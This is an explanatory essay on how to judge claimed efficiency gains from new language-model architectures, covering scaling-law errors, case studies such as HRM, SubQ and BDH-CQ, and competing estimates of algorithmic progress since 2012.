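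Measuring only the loss would have missed some of the worst failures. Attention normally turns its relevance scores into shares that add up to 1. When one change removed that requirement, the model's loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average benchmark score was 16 points lower.

### Good designs that fail their tests

Strict tests also reject some changes that work. The seven promising changes that Zhao and colleagues successfully trained at 3 billion parameters all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Six had failed the corrected test at the smaller size, where the best of the seven had ranked only seventh. All seven gains are measured against a single baseline run. That run may have scored low by chance, but it would have to be off by more than four times the variation at the smaller size to explain even the smallest gain.

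Fixed settings cause the same kind of error. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune any change individually, to avoid giving some changes more attention than others. This method is good for finding changes that a developer can drop into an existing recipe, but poor for judging the designs themselves. One of their failures, hyper-connections, which carries several parallel streams of information between layers, lost 2 points at the smaller size and broke down at the larger one. Their shared code couldn't support part of the original design, so the result is weak evidence about that design.

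Fedus and colleagues argued that a useful change shouldn't need special settings, but they did test how much tuning could help the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. After a short run, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary transformer. They tried 25 configurations, and only two improved on the original settings. The best reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap. But that configuration made the model slightly larger and cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removed most of what made the design distinctive.

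A small test can also miss an advantage that appears only with more compute. Under Gundlach and colleagues' fitted scaling laws, the transformer has no advantage over the LSTM at about 10¹³ operations, so a researcher with only that much compute could reasonably have rejected the transformer. Tay and colleagues found the reverse as well, with some designs winning at small sizes and losing at large ones.

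Researchers can mistakenly reject a method for a long time, as they did with plain gradient descent, or SGD, for transformers. Small batches and a carefully chosen learning rate eventually closed most of its gap with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Earlier comparisons had mostly used large batches, which keep many chips busy but are where SGD does worst. Researchers were right that Adam was the better choice for a company with many chips, but they had mistaken SGD's weakness at large batches for a general weakness on transformers.

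In their own tests, Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage was less than a factor of 2, with no sign that it grew with scale. An architecture that has only been run with a transformer's settings could be in the same position as SGD was. A failure at one scale with borrowed settings is weak evidence, and it is even weaker if training crashed, because a lower learning rate might have prevented the crash.

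### How Kaplan's scaling law went wrong

Even a careful study of a single familiar design can get its scaling wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a transformer's best size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found C^0.50 instead. With 100 times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text, while one following the Chinchilla rule would use 10 times as much of each. Developers who followed the 2020 rule therefore made their models too large and trained them on too little text.

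Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the error to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team had left out the embeddings, the table that links each token to the numbers the model works with. This hardly matters in a large model, but the table can hold more than half of a small model's parameters.

Suppose a small transformer has 6 layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. It has about 19 million parameters in its layers and 26 million in its embedding table. A large one with the same vocabulary, 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has 6.4 billion parameters in its layers and 0.2 billion in its table. The large model is about 150 times the size of the small one, but it seems to be about 340 times the size if you leave out the tables. A study that omits the tables will therefore make the best model size appear to grow too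 fast. Kaplan's models were small enough for this to matter. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with Kaplan's way of counting and at Kaplan's scale, they got results close to Kaplan's.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) took a more direct approach, rebuilding the original experiment and correcting one thing at a time. The rebuilt experiment started with an exponent of 0.88, which was Kaplan's figure before an adjustment for batch size reduced it to 0.73. Counting the operations in the model's last layer, which Kaplan had also left out, lowered the rebuilt experiment's exponent to 0.70.

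Correcting the warmup brought it to 0.60. Warmup is the opening stage of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only a billion tokens, so its training would end before the warmup did. At small budgets, this favored even smaller models, which could train on enough text to get past the warmup. It made little difference at large budgets, so the best size again appeared to grow faster than it really does. Most of the remaining difference came from using the same optimizer settings for small and large models.

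Kaplan's team made these mistakes with only one architecture. In a comparison of two architectures, the same mistakes can affect one more than the other, for example if one has a larger table or needs a longer warmup. The result would look like a real difference in how the two scale.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which combines a slow "planner" module with a fast "worker" module. Sapient described the design as inspired by the brain. With only 27 million parameters, HRM scored 41% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

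ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles and measured 32%. It considered this impressive for such a small model, and the drop from 41% was not large enough to suggest that Sapient had fitted the model to the public puzzles. ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to find out where the score came from. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives these results, all on the public puzzles:

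| Change to the system | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Put an ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | About 5 points lower at most |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of not at all | 13 points higher |
| Run up to 8 rounds of revision instead of a single pass | About twice as high |
| Train only on examples from the 400 test puzzles, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
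| Use 30 rotated, flipped or recolored versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best result |

The planner and worker, which had attracted most of the attention, contributed little. Even the 5 points may overstate their value, because HRM used more compute than the transformer, and ARC Prize matched the two models on parameters but didn't tune the transformer. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes each module as a four-layer transformer, so the modules are not much of a departure from transformers.

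The revision loop is arguably part of the architecture by the definition used here, because it partly determines how the model's computations connect. But ARC Prize found that the loop helped mainly during training. A model trained with many rounds of revision scored over 15 points higher even when it was limited to a single pass for its answer. The loop also works with an ordinary transformer, and the Universal Transformer had a similar one in 2018, so rivals could copy most of any advantage it gave Sapient.

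ARC Prize also noticed that HRM can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. When it answers, HRM receives only the new grid and an identification number for the puzzle, not the puzzle's examples, so it must have learned during training what that number means. In a reply that ARC Prize didn't check, HRM's developers said that giving the model the examples directly had worked well on larger collections of puzzles, but that identification numbers worked much better on a collection as small as ARC's.

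The Tiny Recursive Model, a later model with one network instead of two modules and about 7 million parameters, supports the view that the hierarchy was unnecessary. ARC Prize puts its score on ARC-AGI-1 at about 45%. But it is also hard to tell what produced this score. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original work left it unclear how much of the performance came from the architecture, from extra computing at test time or from knowledge specific to the puzzles.

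### HRM-Text

In 2026, Sapient applied the same idea to language. It trained HRM-Text, a model with a billion parameters, in two days on 16 GPUs for about $1,500. The Indian Express reports that the model scored 60.7% on MMLU and 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with two to seven billion parameters have comparable scores, but they used an estimated 96 to 432 times as much compute.

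If the architecture were responsible for all of this, it would be one of the largest gains anyone has measured. But Sapient changed much more than the architecture:

- **Data.** The other models learned mostly from trillions of tokens of raw text. HRM-Text learned from 40 billion tokens of selected instructions and responses.
- **Objective.** As *HRM-Text* (2026) explains, the training program counted errors only in the response, so the model spent no effort on learning to predict the instruction.
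- **Attention.** While reading an instruction, the model can look both forward and backward. Most language models can look only backward.

The benchmarks consist of questions and answers, so training on instructions and responses is close to practicing for the test. Sapient also removed "thinking" text from the data, which suggests that existing reasoning models wrote some of the responses. If so, part of HRM-Text's ability came from models that cost far more than $1,500 to train.

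To separate these effects, someone would have to train an ordinary transformer on the same 40 billion tokens, with the same objective, form of attention and compute, and compare it with HRM-Text. Until then, the factor of 96 to 432 describes Sapient's whole method. Guan Wang, Sapient's chief executive, said the product was not yet a replacement for ChatGPT.

### SubQ

Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, announced its SubQ model in May 2026. Its attention method, which the company calls Subquadratic Sparse Attention, selects a few other tokens for each token to attend to, based on their content. The company says the computation, including the selection, grows only in proportion to the text's length. In *Introducing SubQ*, Dangel (2026) called SubQ "the first LLM built on a fully subquadratic architecture" and a ground-up redesign of attention.

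Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) reports that SSA processes input 7.2 times faster than FlashAttention-2, a fast program for standard attention, at 128,000 tokens and 52.2 times faster at a million. Another table on the same page gives 6.88 and 56.2.

The data company Appen evaluated these claims. *Technical Benchmark Brief* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) reports that at a million tokens, SubQ's attention took 0.38 seconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, 56 times as long. SubQ also did well on most tests of finding information in long texts, although its accuracy on one kind of task fell from 96% to 68% as the task got harder. It resolved 81.8% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* concluded that independent tests supported much of what the startup had claimed,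 though doubts remained.

Appen tested the model only through Subquadratic's interface and never saw its weights, so it could check how well the system performed but not how much of that performance came from the new attention mechanism. This matters because Subquadratic hadn't trained the model from scratch. Verdict reports that the company conceded this after a former OpenAI researcher called SubQ "almost surely a sparse attention fine tune" of an existing open model.

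In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues say they built the next version by taking an open-weight model, replacing its attention and extending, in stages, the length of text it could handle. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) adds that this involved about a trillion tokens of further training. Dangel's "ground-up redesign" referred to attention, so it is compatible with starting from someone else's model. But the new version's 85.4% on a test of graduate-level science probably owes much to the original model's developers.

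Because Subquadratic started from an existing model, it could have run a clean experiment by giving the original the same further training with its old attention and comparing the two. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't run controlled comparisons across architectures. In their experiments, the amount of training on long texts was the most consistent predictor of how well a model could retrieve information from such texts.

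The speed-up applies only to attention. If attention takes half of the processing time at 128,000 tokens, making it 7.2 times faster would make the whole model about 1.8 times faster. On the same assumption, attention would take about 89% of the time at a million tokens, and a 52-fold speed-up would make the whole model about 8 times faster. Ramirez and colleagues measured the two kinds of attention as equally fast at about 16,000 tokens, so someone who asks a chatbot a short question would gain nothing.

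SubQ also competes with the sparse attention that the Chinese company DeepSeek already uses, although DeepSeek's selection step still compares every pair of tokens. By Ramirez and colleagues' own calculations, SubQ's attention needs 64.5 times fewer operations than ordinary attention at a million tokens, but only 17 times fewer than the attention in DeepSeek's V3.2. At 128,000 tokens, it needs 8 times fewer than ordinary attention and 3.2 times fewer than V3.2's. DeepSeek's newer V4 compresses the text before selecting from it, so SubQ's advantage over V4 may be smaller still. Ramirez and colleagues say their settings were conservative and that attention four times as sparse did well in limited tests. Using sparser attention would increase all of these figures.

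Subquadratic is also unusually frank about the limits of a narrow benchmark. In May, it had presented its score on MRCR, a test of finding several items in a long text, as its clearest evidence that the model could really use long inputs. While developing the next version, the team found that the models with the best MRCR scores were not consistently the best at analyzing code or contracts, and that raising the score sometimes made models worse at this work. The team then began relying more on RULER, which has a wider range of tasks.

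### BDH-CQ

In August 2026, the company Pathway presented BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters. A typical reasoning model writes out its steps in words, whereas BDH-CQ repeatedly updates an internal set of numbers, without using more memory as the updates continue. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that it solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with two attempts at each, at a computed cost of $0.00070 per puzzle.

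The comparison was with GPT 5.6 Luna, OpenAI's entry-level reasoning model, at its low setting. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Luna scored slightly higher but cost about 11 times as much, or roughly 0.8 cents per puzzle.

Luna can also write code and answer questions on almost any subject, while Pathway trained BDH-CQ on puzzles in the style of ARC. A specialized model should do its own task more cheaply than a general one, whatever its architecture. The factor of 11 therefore combines the effects of design, size and specialization. A better test of the design would be to compare BDH-CQ with a 150-million-parameter transformer that Pathway had trained on the same puzzles. HRM's history suggests that such a transformer might come close to matching BDH-CQ, especially if it could revise its answers.

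BDH-CQ has one clear advantage over HRM: it learns each puzzle's rule from the examples when it answers, so it can attempt puzzles it has never seen. HRM's verified run cost $1.48 per puzzle, but that included training, so it is not comparable to BDH-CQ's cost.

Live Science reports that two outside researchers reproduced the result. One of them, Łukasz Kaiser, helped invent the transformer and said Pathway had shown that architecture, not just scale, can drive the next leap in AI reasoning. Reproducing a score is good evidence that the score is correct, but it doesn't show what caused it. ARC Prize had also approximately reproduced HRM's score before finding that the new architecture contributed little. Pathway plans to build a version with 600 billion parameters, 4,000 times as many as BDH-CQ. That would test whether the approach works at scale, although it would need to be compared with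 a transformer of similar size and training.

### Questions to ask about a new claim

1. **What differs between the two models?** Compare their data, objective, size, optimizer and training length as well as their design. If several of these differ, the gain belongs to the whole package until someone tests the design separately.
2. **Did the baseline get a fair chance?** Its score should match what other researchers get from it, and both designs should have had a similar number of tuning runs.
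3. **Could the gain be chance?** Look for repeated runs with different seeds. If the researchers tried twenty ideas and reported the best, the evidence has to be much stronger than for a single idea.
4. **What happens as compute grows?** Results at three or more budgets can show whether the gain is growing or shrinking. A single budget can't.
5. **Is the comparison with what competitors use now?** A large gain over an old or deliberately simple design may be a small gain over the best current one.
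6. **How much ordinary work benefits?** For a speed claim, find the length at which the advantage begins and the effect on the whole model. For a benchmark score, check tasks that the developer didn't choose.
7. **Has anyone else reproduced it in different code?** If so, find out whether they tested the cause of the gain or only the final score.
8. **If the design failed, did it have settings of its own?** A design that lost with another design's learning rate, at one small size, deserves another test before anyone rules it out.

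## What past changes of architecture were worth

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. This is the best-known estimate of past progress, and it covers much more than architecture. Researchers who have tried to break it down disagree about both the total and its parts.

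### Where the 22,000 comes from

Ho and colleagues didn't train old and new designs side by side. They collected published results on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection. For 231 models they knew the date, the size, the amount of training text and the loss. They then fitted a scaling law in which the date matters too:

**loss = A/(N·e^(g·t))^α + B/(D·e^(h·t))^β**

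N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a reference date. The formula treats a later model as if it had more parameters and more training text than it did. The growth rates, g and h, are chosen to best fit the published losses. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, and extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the figure of 22,000. Later papers often date that figure from 2012, when the dataset begins.

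Small errors in the halving time greatly change the total gain. The 8.4-month estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold, while 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about the figure of 22,000. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000. They couldn't separate better text from better use of the same text, so their estimate includes progress in data. Developers also tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. They estimated that compute grew about a millionfold over the same years and concluded that it contributed more to the improvement than new methods did.

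They also estimated that the transformer gained a factor of 7.2 over earlier designs, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, which is about a fifth of the total when measured in doublings. But their method assumes that the transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every budget. If its advantage instead grew as developers bought more chips, they could have mistaken that growth for an effect of time.

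Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic objection. Developers choose how much text and compute to use after they have seen how good their methods are. Suppose a company with very good methods can release the best model using a modest amount of text, while a weaker rival needs far more. Large amounts of text then go with poor methods in the data, so extra text appears to help less than it does, and the fit overstates the progress that came with time. If the companies with the most text also have the best methods, the fit understates that progress.

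Some evidence suggests that the first problem is the real one. β, which measures how fast loss falls with more text, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so it could be nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference in β to the size of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on how developers made their choices.

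Because the rate compounds, a ninefold error in it matters far more than a ninefold error in the total. If the error applied to the whole estimate, correcting it would shrink the gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Controlled comparisons of LSTMs and transformers have found a larger gain than that from a single change, so the full correction is probably too large. Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, nevertheless called the objection potentially devastating. Whitfill would prefer to run experiments in which researchers set the compute and the methods themselves.

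### Rebuilding the old designs

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, trying eight rates at each of eleven widths. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, so a university group could repeat them.

The first ablations used a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. No single change reduced the compute needed by as much as a factor of 2. Moving the normalization step reduced it the most, by a factor of 1.87, and replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW reduced it by a factor of 1.67. A simpler form of normalization gave a factor of only 1.09, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made less than a 5% difference.

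All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this by estimates from other studies for changes they couldn't test: 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better tokenizers. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained if the estimated total gain of 22,000-fold is right.

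Gundlach and colleagues explain the missing factor by saying that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The gap is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, but their fitted curves give 29 at a loss of 4.4 and about 77 at the compute budgets typical of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer. They compare the 77 with a figure of 60 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. The 60 actually comes from an older study of English-to-French translation that Ho and colleagues cite, and Ho and colleagues' own estimate was 7.2.

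At 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the extrapolated total is 3,360. Gains multiply, so the parts are easiest to compare in doublings, which add.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Correcting the split between model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
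| Mixtures of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360** | **11.7** | **100%** |

The transformer and the corrected split together account for 88%. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the changes since the LSTM give a gain of only about 20 times, so a developer with a small budget gained much less from the same published ideas.

The published fits reproduce these totals only if 1.3 × 10²² operations is the newer model's budget. The claim is therefore that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,360 times as many, to match a 2023 model trained with that budget. The factor saved would be smaller if the newer model only had to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, which would be a weaker model.

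Other totals circulate because Gundlach and colleagues have revised their paper. Commentary on earlier versions gives 6,930 for the same period and more than 20,000 at 10²³ operations.

### What correcting Kaplan's error was worth

The second row of the table shows the value of replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and text with the Chinchilla rule. This is not a change of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla study's fitted law is correct and worked out how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule.

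For a training run of 10²³ operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens of text. Under the Chinchilla law, the best choice is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. A developer who followed the Chinchilla law could match the 220-billion-parameter model with about a seventh of the compute.

The gain depends heavily on the budget. Their formula gives almost exactly 1 (no gain) at 10¹⁹ operations, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at the 2023 budget and about 7 at 10²³. Kaplan's rule did little harm at the small budgets where researchers could easily test it, which helps explain why the error lasted two years. Ho and colleagues' own calculation gave 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time.

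All these figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterward. Nobody knows which rule many of them used, so the historical gain may be smaller. A rival could copy this improvement more easily than any design, since it only had to change two numbers in its training plan.

### How much of the 3,360 to believe

The largest training runs in these experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual rule of thumb. The transformer's curve has to continue unchanged for another five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 compute budgets. The LSTM's curve has to continue for about eight, because it must reach the size at which an LSTM would match the newer model, and nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near that scale.

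The curves fit the experiments closely, but that is weak evidence of how they continue beyond the measured range. Gundlach and colleagues tested the extrapolation by changing the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, which moves an exponent by only 0.0065. The total ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ operations is held at its measured value, and from 17 to 2.16 million if it isn't. The narrower range is the better guide, because the second method also shifts the curve away from the measured losses. In every case, the transformer and the corrected split account for most of the total. Changing the assumed irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 had much less effect.

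The LSTM baseline is a bigger worry because it had a single layer at every size, while the transformers got deeper as they got wider. Gundlach and colleagues tried two layers and found them worse at every size, with a smaller scaling exponent, and earlier studies of small LSTMs are consistent with this. But one layer may stop being the best choice long before 10²² operations, and choosing the depth freely at each size might give a steeper curve. The baseline also leaves out later recurrent designs such as the xLSTM. That is reasonable for a history of progress since 2012, but it means 352 is not the transformer's advantage over the best recurrent network anyone could build.

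The length of the text could bias the comparison in either direction. All the models read only 128 tokens at a time, and transformers probably gain more from longer texts. However, training adjusted the LSTM using only 32 tokens at a time, which may have made it harder for it to learn long-range connections. Gundlach and colleagues took this setting from earlier LSTM research.

Epoch AI criticized an earlier version of the paper on similar grounds. In its newsletter, it called the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic and pointed out that the strength of the scale dependence might change with scale. It also noted that Gundlach and colleagues took their figure for data from other studies and left out post-training. Epoch AI still thought the results gave considerable support to the idea that much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few changes.

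Evidence from other fields is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers also improved faster with compute than LSTMs did. They cite other studies in which changing the architecture hardly affected the scaling exponent.

The rough agreement between 3,360 and 22,000 is weak evidence, because the second number could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction. It is also unclear whether scale dependence explains Ho and colleagues' result. Their data include models from the same year with very different compute budgets, so the fit could in principle separate the effect of time from that of compute. But versions in which the exponents changed over time fitted about as well as the preferred one, so the data aren't good enough to decide between the two explanations.

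The figure for mixtures of experts is probably too low for current models. Gundlach and colleagues count them as a constant factor of 2, but the gain that Tian and colleagues measured grew with compute. Replacing the 2 with the 7 that Tian and colleagues predict would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. Forethought argues on this basis that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much progress depends on scale. They answer that the better methods for choosing the number of experts came after 2023, when their study ends. Theory doesn't settle whether the gain grows with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses how adding experts can mainly change the scaling law's constants and leave its exponents alone, in which case the gain would be the same at every budget.

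The experiments are therefore good evidence that the transformer gave a gain of around 8 times at very small scale, and that the gain grew with scale. A gain in the hundreds by 2023 is plausible, but 352 is much more precise than the evidence supports.

### Data against recipes since 2019

Most of these gains come from replacing the LSTM, which developers had largely done by 2019. Patel and Han's experiment, published in September 2026, covers the years since then. It also tests the effect of data directly, which Gundlach and colleagues did not do.

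Patel and Han used seven yearly recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and seven text collections. The collections range from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which selects pages with a trained classifier. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. They also trained models at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations with at least three seeds, choosing the best model size each time. They used the same tokenizer for all the models and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

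Improvements in data gave a factor of 12.0 at 10¹⁹ operations, which is nearly twice as many doublings as the factor of 3.7 from recipes. The two kinds of improvement were also largely independent. The sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and a fixed effect for each text collection explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the newest recipes didn't need the newest data to work.

Newer data wasn't always better. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older Reddit-based collection. Patel and Han suspect that its extra material helped little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of programming or law might have ranked the two differently.

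The factor of 3.7 fits fairly well with the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found for changes made after 2017. But Patel and Han don't think recipes matter so little in large models. As models and computer clusters grow, training becomes too slow, runs out of memory or breaks down. Much of the research on recipes went into removing these obstacles, most of which never arise in small models.

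They expect data quality to matter less in large models. Useless text harms a small model because it has little capacity, while a large one can absorb a lot of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large training run would have to repeat dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Another study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that, at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, although it claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection.

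For both reasons, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 probably exaggerates data's share of progress at the frontier. On the other hand, Patel and Han tested only public collections, most of them drawn from the same crawl of the web, whereas companies also buy material from experts and generate text with their own models. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most supposedly algorithmic progress comes from data. He pointed out that two companies that supply such material each had revenue of about $1 billion, and that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's much weaker Llama 2. Qwen3 was also trained on more text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data quality, but it shows how much models can improve without a new architecture.

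Some of the gain attributed to data comes from compute that another model used. A small model can learn from a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Counting the larger model's training compute as well makes the saving look much smaller.

How much of the progress comes from better data also depends on how progress is measured. Text that resembles exam questions can raise benchmark scores a lot while hardly changing the loss on Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues' 22,000 is a gain on loss, so we can't simply count Patel and Han's factor of 12 as part of it. One of Gundlach's co-authors made a similar point to readers of an earlier version of the paper, whose total of 6,930 left only a factor of about 3 unexplained. The co-author said the team wasn't claiming that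 better data fills that gap, and that they measured progress by loss, not by performance on tasks.

### Ten times or a thousand times

People who follow the field closely disagree even more about the years since the transformer. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimated that improvements to the learning method have saved about a factor of 10 since 2018, excluding the transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule. He had guessed 3 to 5 before readers persuaded him to raise the figure. His estimate includes a factor of 2 to 3 from mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 from the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2 from everything they left out. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher and says he has no experience training language models.

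Amodei, who runs a company that trains AI models, estimated in early 2025 that frequent small improvements and occasional tenfold ones together cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of 4 each year. Byrnes worked out that this must mean a reduction of at least 3,000 times over seven years, because three tenfold improvements alone would make 1,000.

That reading is a little unfair. Amodei gave 4 as the current yearly rate and cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68. If the rate rose steadily between them, the total over seven years would be about 1,000. Part of the rise may come from counting more things, since Amodei says the 1.68 left out hardware and the efficiency of running models on it. But 1,000 is still a hundred times Byrnes's figure.

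Much of the difference could come from definitions. Amodei includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips, and he describes DeepSeek's advances in its V3 model as mostly engineering efficiency. Byrnes puts such work in a separate category and thinks it is easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. The company buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. Training is now 1.5 times more efficient than it was at 40%, but compared with the original cluster, the company has only added chips.

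Published figures for the efficiency of large training runs support Byrnes on this point. One reader of his post collected them and found 30% in 2019, 46% in 2022 and between 38% and 55% in 2024. These differ by less than a factor of 2, and efficiency can't exceed 100%, so this kind of work can't add a factor of 4 every year.

Adding the excluded categories back brings the two accounts much closer. Byrnes's 10, multiplied by 3.7 for the corrected split, 12 for data and 2 for better use of chips, comes to nearly 900. This is only a rough check, because the factors were measured at different scales and in different ways, and gains measured separately usually overlap. It is also unclear whether Amodei meant to include data, since his wording suggests that he didn't but some readers assumed he did.

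Byrnes did his own check with nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, or about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, better use of chips 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

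Byrnes's critics think he relies too much on the few changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. One critic listed more than a dozen other changes in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, including the Muon optimizer, which the critic thought was worth a factor of about 2 on its own. The critic also noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two later families of public models on one benchmark with about a tenth of the compute, and that no method described in its paper obviously explained this. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Either could be right, because it is usually hard to separate the effects of methods and data when comparing finished models.

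Unpublished methods could also explain part of the disagreement. If the large companies have found several tenfold improvements that nobody else knows about, an estimate from public papers will miss them. But a company that measures each improvement separately and multiplies the results will overstate its total, as Gundlach and colleagues' ablations did.

A frontier company could settle most of this by taking a transformer recipe from 2018, correcting the split between size and data, and training it on today's text and chips at several budgets up to perhaps 10²⁴ operations. If the old recipe needed about 10 times as much compute as the company's current one to perform as well, Byrnes would be right about learning methods. If it needed hundreds of times as much, or couldn't train at all at the larger budgets, Amodei's improvements would be mostly real changes in method. Patel and Han have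 run a small version of this experiment. Their figure of 3.7 is closer to Byrnes's, but their budgets were too low to rule out Amodei's.

### A few large gains and many small ones

Most changes to architecture since 2012 have saved less than half the compute, and one has saved far more than all the others.

| Change of architecture | Gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 7.9 to 29 | Fits to small training runs |
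| The same change at 2023 budgets | Probably hundreds | Extrapolation |
| Dense transformer to mixture of experts | 2 to 7 | Earlier studies, and Tian and colleagues at 10²² operations |
| Moving the normalization step | 1.87 | Ablation |
| Full attention to a hybrid | 1.2 to 1.9 | Three studies with different baselines |
| Newer encoding of word positions | 1.44 | Ablation |
| Newer activation function | 1.17 | Ablation |
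| Simpler normalization | 1.09 | Ablation |

The table includes only changes developers kept, so the real distribution is even more uneven. Most of the 40 or so modifications that Narang and colleagues tested in 2021 had no meaningful effect, and nobody has counted the ideas researchers dropped without publishing. The small gains also overlap, so together they are worth less than the table suggests.

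Over the whole period, the gains from architecture are closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to what Hanson expected, since a single change accounts for most of the measured gain. The years since 2018 fit Hanson's view better, because known design improvements other than mixtures of experts have been small, and in Patel and Han's experiment better data helped more than all the changes to the recipe.

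There is much more evidence about the size of these gains than about how often large ones occur. The transformer is the only change of its size in the record from 2012 to 2023, except perhaps for mixtures of experts, whose gain is approaching tenfold at current budgets. Amodei describes occasional tenfold improvements, which would make large gains considerably more common, but he doesn't say what they were or how many were changes of architecture.

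## From a better design to a lead over rivals

A developer's lead over its rivals is a length of time. It depends on how fast the rivals are improving without the developer's new design and how soon they can copy it, so knowing that the design cuts compute by a factor of ten isn't enough to work out the lead.

### Turning a multiplier into months

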